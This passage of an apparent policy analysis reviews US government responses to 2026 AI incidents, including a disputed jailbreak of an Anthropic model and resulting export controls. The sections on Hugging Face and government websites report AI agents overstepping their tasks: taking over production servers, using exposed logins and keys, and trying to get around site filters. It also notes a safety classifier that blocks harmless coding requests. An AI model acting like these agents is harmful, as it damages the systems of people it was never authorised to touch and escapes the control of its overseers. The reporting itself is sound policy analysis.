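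The later technical evidence mostly favours Anthropic. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's method got the model to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, three less capable models found the same flaws, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, did both. If these results are right, taking Fable 5 away denied attackers very little.

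Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions a system's defenders would ask. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the controls, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

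The warning therefore looks like a false alarm based on the public evidence, but some doubt remains because the government has not published its own evidence.

Officials may still have been right to act on the Friday. They had a credible source, a second opinion from the NSA and a developer that wouldn't pause. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the AI blogger Zvi concludes that there was no real jailbreak but thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down when asked. He argues that the White House needs the power to demand this and deserves some deference in an emergency, but that someone must then examine its claims.

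This response went wrong in the examination. The most useful check, trying Amazon's method on weaker models, was quick. Anthropic said on the evening of June 12 that other public models could find the same flaws, and CAISI could have repeated the comparison over the weekend rather than rely on the company's word. A three-day hold would have allowed time for that and required much weaker evidence than an open-ended withdrawal.

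Instead, the controls lasted 18 days, and the public had to wait one more day for access. During that time, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. Anthropic says it stops Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. When Commerce lifted the controls, it cited Anthropic's promises to report security risks and malicious use and to work with the government on how it releases future models. Cyber Security News (2026) notes that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke those promises. The promises are formally voluntary, but Anthropic is unlikely to treat them that way after losing its two best models for 18 days.

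Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of a jailbreak. It would score four things:

1. How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
2. How many kinds of attack it helps with.
3. How little effort it takes to turn into a real attack.
4. How easily other people could find or obtain it.

Amazon's method would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same work. It would probably score high on the fourth, because Anthropic describes it as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. An official would need a rule for combining the scores. The sensible rule would let a very low first score rule out an emergency, since a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools isn't urgent, however easy it is to find.

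### The attack on Hugging Face

The government responded quickly to the Fable warning, and its response was probably mistaken. A month later, it did much less, although nobody disputed that the danger was real.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios, which cites OpenAI's technical account. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible and said so publicly the next day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026). So the US government knew by July 21 at the latest, 10 days after the attack began. It is unclear whether either company told officials privately before then.

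A week after the disclosure, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman was in Washington and expected to meet officials from the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). He said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause training. The same day, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development.

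The first known step that reduced the danger therefore came from the developer, OpenAI, much as scientists had halted their own recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. But the scientists' halt was public and lasted until the rules were nearly ready, while OpenAI decided alone when to pause and when to resume.

Official inquiries took longer. Senator Josh Hawley opened one into OpenAI in the second week of September, about seven weeks after the company's disclosure. On September 30 an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the FTC had started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, though people have tended to see the investigation as a response to it. The start date isn't public, so the FTC's response time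 to any particular warning can't be calculated.

An inquiry can make a company more careful while it lasts and supply evidence for a later rule, but it doesn't stop an AI agent. Existing criminal law was also poorly suited to the problem. The June order had told the Attorney General to prioritise cases against "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into a computer, but less than six weeks later, AI agents broke into one without any person having told them to.

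### Agents on US government websites

AI agents had been probing US government websites before the Hugging Face attack. On June 17 they sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site that holds civil rights data on schools. The requests included a crude, failed attempt to get around the site's normal filters. Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, found the traffic in public web archives and told the department on September 25 (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*).

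That is exactly 100 days. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, which happened a day later by the American calendar. The department heard from outsiders while OpenAI was still investigating the episode.

The agents seem to have had an innocent task. Their requests match a question in a public test of research skills: which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to reported victims of race-related harassment? More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", which suggests they came from OpenAI but doesn't prove it. Many went through a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages for its users. The department's records may therefore have shown an archive collecting pages, which would help explain why nobody is known to have raised an alarm.

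| Site | Who found the activity | When the agency heard |
|---|---|---|
| Education Department | Transluce | September 25, 100 days later |
| Census Bureau | OpenAI's review | "In recent weeks", as of September 25 |
| SEC | OpenAI's review | "In recent weeks", as of September 25 |
| FBI crime statistics | Kenneth DeGraff, an outside researcher | Unknown |

The Census and SEC entries come from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, which relays New York Times reporting. One AI agent got Census data using login details left exposed online. Others copied public SEC information to an online forum. The exact dates of these episodes aren't public, so there is no way to calculate how long OpenAI took to tell each agency. DeGraff found agents using exposed digital keys on the FBI's site, and Fortune (2026) reported it on September 9, more than two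 weeks before OpenAI's wider announcement.

The late notice probably did little harm. All the information involved appears to have been public, and the Education Department said its reviews found no effect on its website or databases. But OpenAI and outside researchers judged these cases minor before the agencies heard the evidence. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that Altman said OpenAI was ranking incidents by severity and hadn't disclosed them as fast as it would have liked. Ranking by severity is a reasonable way to order an investigation of billions of test runs, but it is a weaker reason for not sending a website's owner a two-line notice.

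Former officials gave a general warning in August that autonomous agents might intrude on government systems by accident (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*). Such intrusions had by then been happening for at least six weeks.

In public statements, the SEC said it was in contact with OpenAI and knew of no unauthorised access to non-public information, and the Commerce Department said the Census data was public. It is unclear whether any of the agencies changed their defences.

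### The autumn's agreements

The largest political responses came in late September. On September 25, 66 days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, the United States announced a channel for it and China to tell each other about AI incidents, along with a regular dialogue on advanced AI. The announcement came after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

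Neither had been tested much by early December. Officials have met the accord's signers, but the companies have until December 31 to hire their auditors, so it is too early to say whether they will. The two governments planned another exchange by November, but it is unclear whether it took place or whether either side has used the incident channel. The channel could be valuable if an agent from one country attacks systems in the other and officials have hours to show that nobody ordered it, but this depends on someone answering at the other end, and announcing the channel doesn't guarantee that.

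The record below separates the main American responses by what they required.

| Date | Response | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| July 21, 2023 | Seven companies make safety commitments | Voluntary pledge |
| October 30, 2023 | Biden's executive order | Binding on developers of the most powerful models, until January 2025 |
| April 7, 2026 | Bessent and Powell brief bank chiefs | Advice |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump's executive order | Binding on agencies, voluntary for developers |
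| June 12, 2026 | Export-control letter to Anthropic | Binding on one developer, for 18 days |
| June 30, 2026 | Commerce lifts the controls in return for promises | Pledge, backed by the threat of new controls |
| September 2026 | Senate inquiry into OpenAI | Inquiry |
| September 25, 2026 | US–China incident channel | Agreement between governments |
| September 29, 2026 | White House accord | Voluntary pledge |
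| September 30, 2026 | FTC confirms its investigation | Inquiry |
| October 4, 2026 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Coordination between agencies |

Only two of these responses were binding on a developer, and neither was still in force by December 2026. The EU had binding powers by then, but in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases it had used them only to ask questions.

Press coverage can make governments look more active than they were. Five of the eleven entries in this record fall within the ten days from September 25 to October 4, if the Senate's continuing inquiry counts as one. None of the five required a developer to change how it trained or tested a model.

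### The Pentagon's 30 days

American agencies can set themselves short deadlines when their leaders want to. In January 2026, the Pentagon issued an instruction to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of release. It did so under existing law, using a mechanism called the Joint Acceleration Reserve to move resources faster, as Enow describes. Five months later, the June order gave the government at most 30 days with a new model, and only if the developer agreed.

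The contrast is somewhat unfair, because the Pentagon was giving orders to its own staff about equipment they wanted. An agency that restricts a model needs a law that covers the case and has to act against a private company that may sue. Buying a tool that turns out badly also tends to embarrass fewer people than switching off a product that hundreds of millions use.

It is unclear how often the Pentagon has met the deadline in the January instruction, and the White House missed its own deadline for a new policy on dangerous biological research by more than ten months. Still, the instruction shows that leaders can set a short deadline and name who has to meet it despite the obstacles usually blamed for delay, such as procurement rules and a shortage of specialists. No comparable instruction requires a civilian agency to check a serious warning about a new model within, say, three days.

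### Slow, or choosing not to regulate

Time without a binding rule counts as delay only if a government wants to act and hasn't managed to. The Trump administration could have acted but has mostly decided, openly, against binding rules. In its June order, it refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and states that nothing in the section on new models authorises compulsory licensing. When Trump cancelled the May signing, he said he didn't want a regulatory "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China.

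A serious argument for this choice is that the danger from models like Mythos comes from flaws that already exist in the world's software, and the lasting remedy is to find and fix them. Defenders need the best models for that work. A rule that delays those models in the United States also delays the repairs, while Chinese open-weight models are "only months behind", according to the security experts' letter. On that view, a month of regulatory caution uses up a quarter of a four-month window.

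The evidence in April also came mostly from laboratories, and a rule written then would have been hard to remove later. The Fable episode strengthens this argument, because the administration probably got the facts wrong the one time it bound a developer in 2026. According to Nolan, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make developers less open with the government about their models. That would be a loss, because officials depend on developers for most of what they know. Voluntary cooperation has meanwhile produced early access to models, shared intelligence and, in OpenAI's case, a delayed launch.

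The claim about China is the weakest part of the case. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that nobody has substantiated the view that regulation would make the United States lose a race it must win, and that even some large technology companies don't share it. CSIS largely agrees with the administration about helping defenders and supports the 30-day review before release, but it wants the review to also cover biological and nuclear dangers and models that manipulate their evaluators or copy themselves.

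The administration hasn't kept to its choice consistently either. Ten days after ruling out compulsory licensing, it used a private letter to stop the distribution of two models. An official then told Axios that any future model at Mythos's level would have to go through the government first, which one person familiar with the matter called "a de-facto licensing regime". Companies now face something close to a licensing requirement, but without the published tests, time limits or right of appeal that a licensing law would normally contain. Both Anthropic, which wants a statutory process, and opponents of any licensing have reason to object.

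Much of the delay in these cases was also unrelated to regulation. A government that opposes new rules for developers can still publish a phone number for urgent warnings, ask CAISI to check a jailbreak within a weekend, and tell every agency to pass on news of a rogue agent the same day. These steps would not slow a model's release. The administration began designing a reporting system in October 2026, three months after the Hugging Face attack, a delay better described as slowness than as a deliberate choice.
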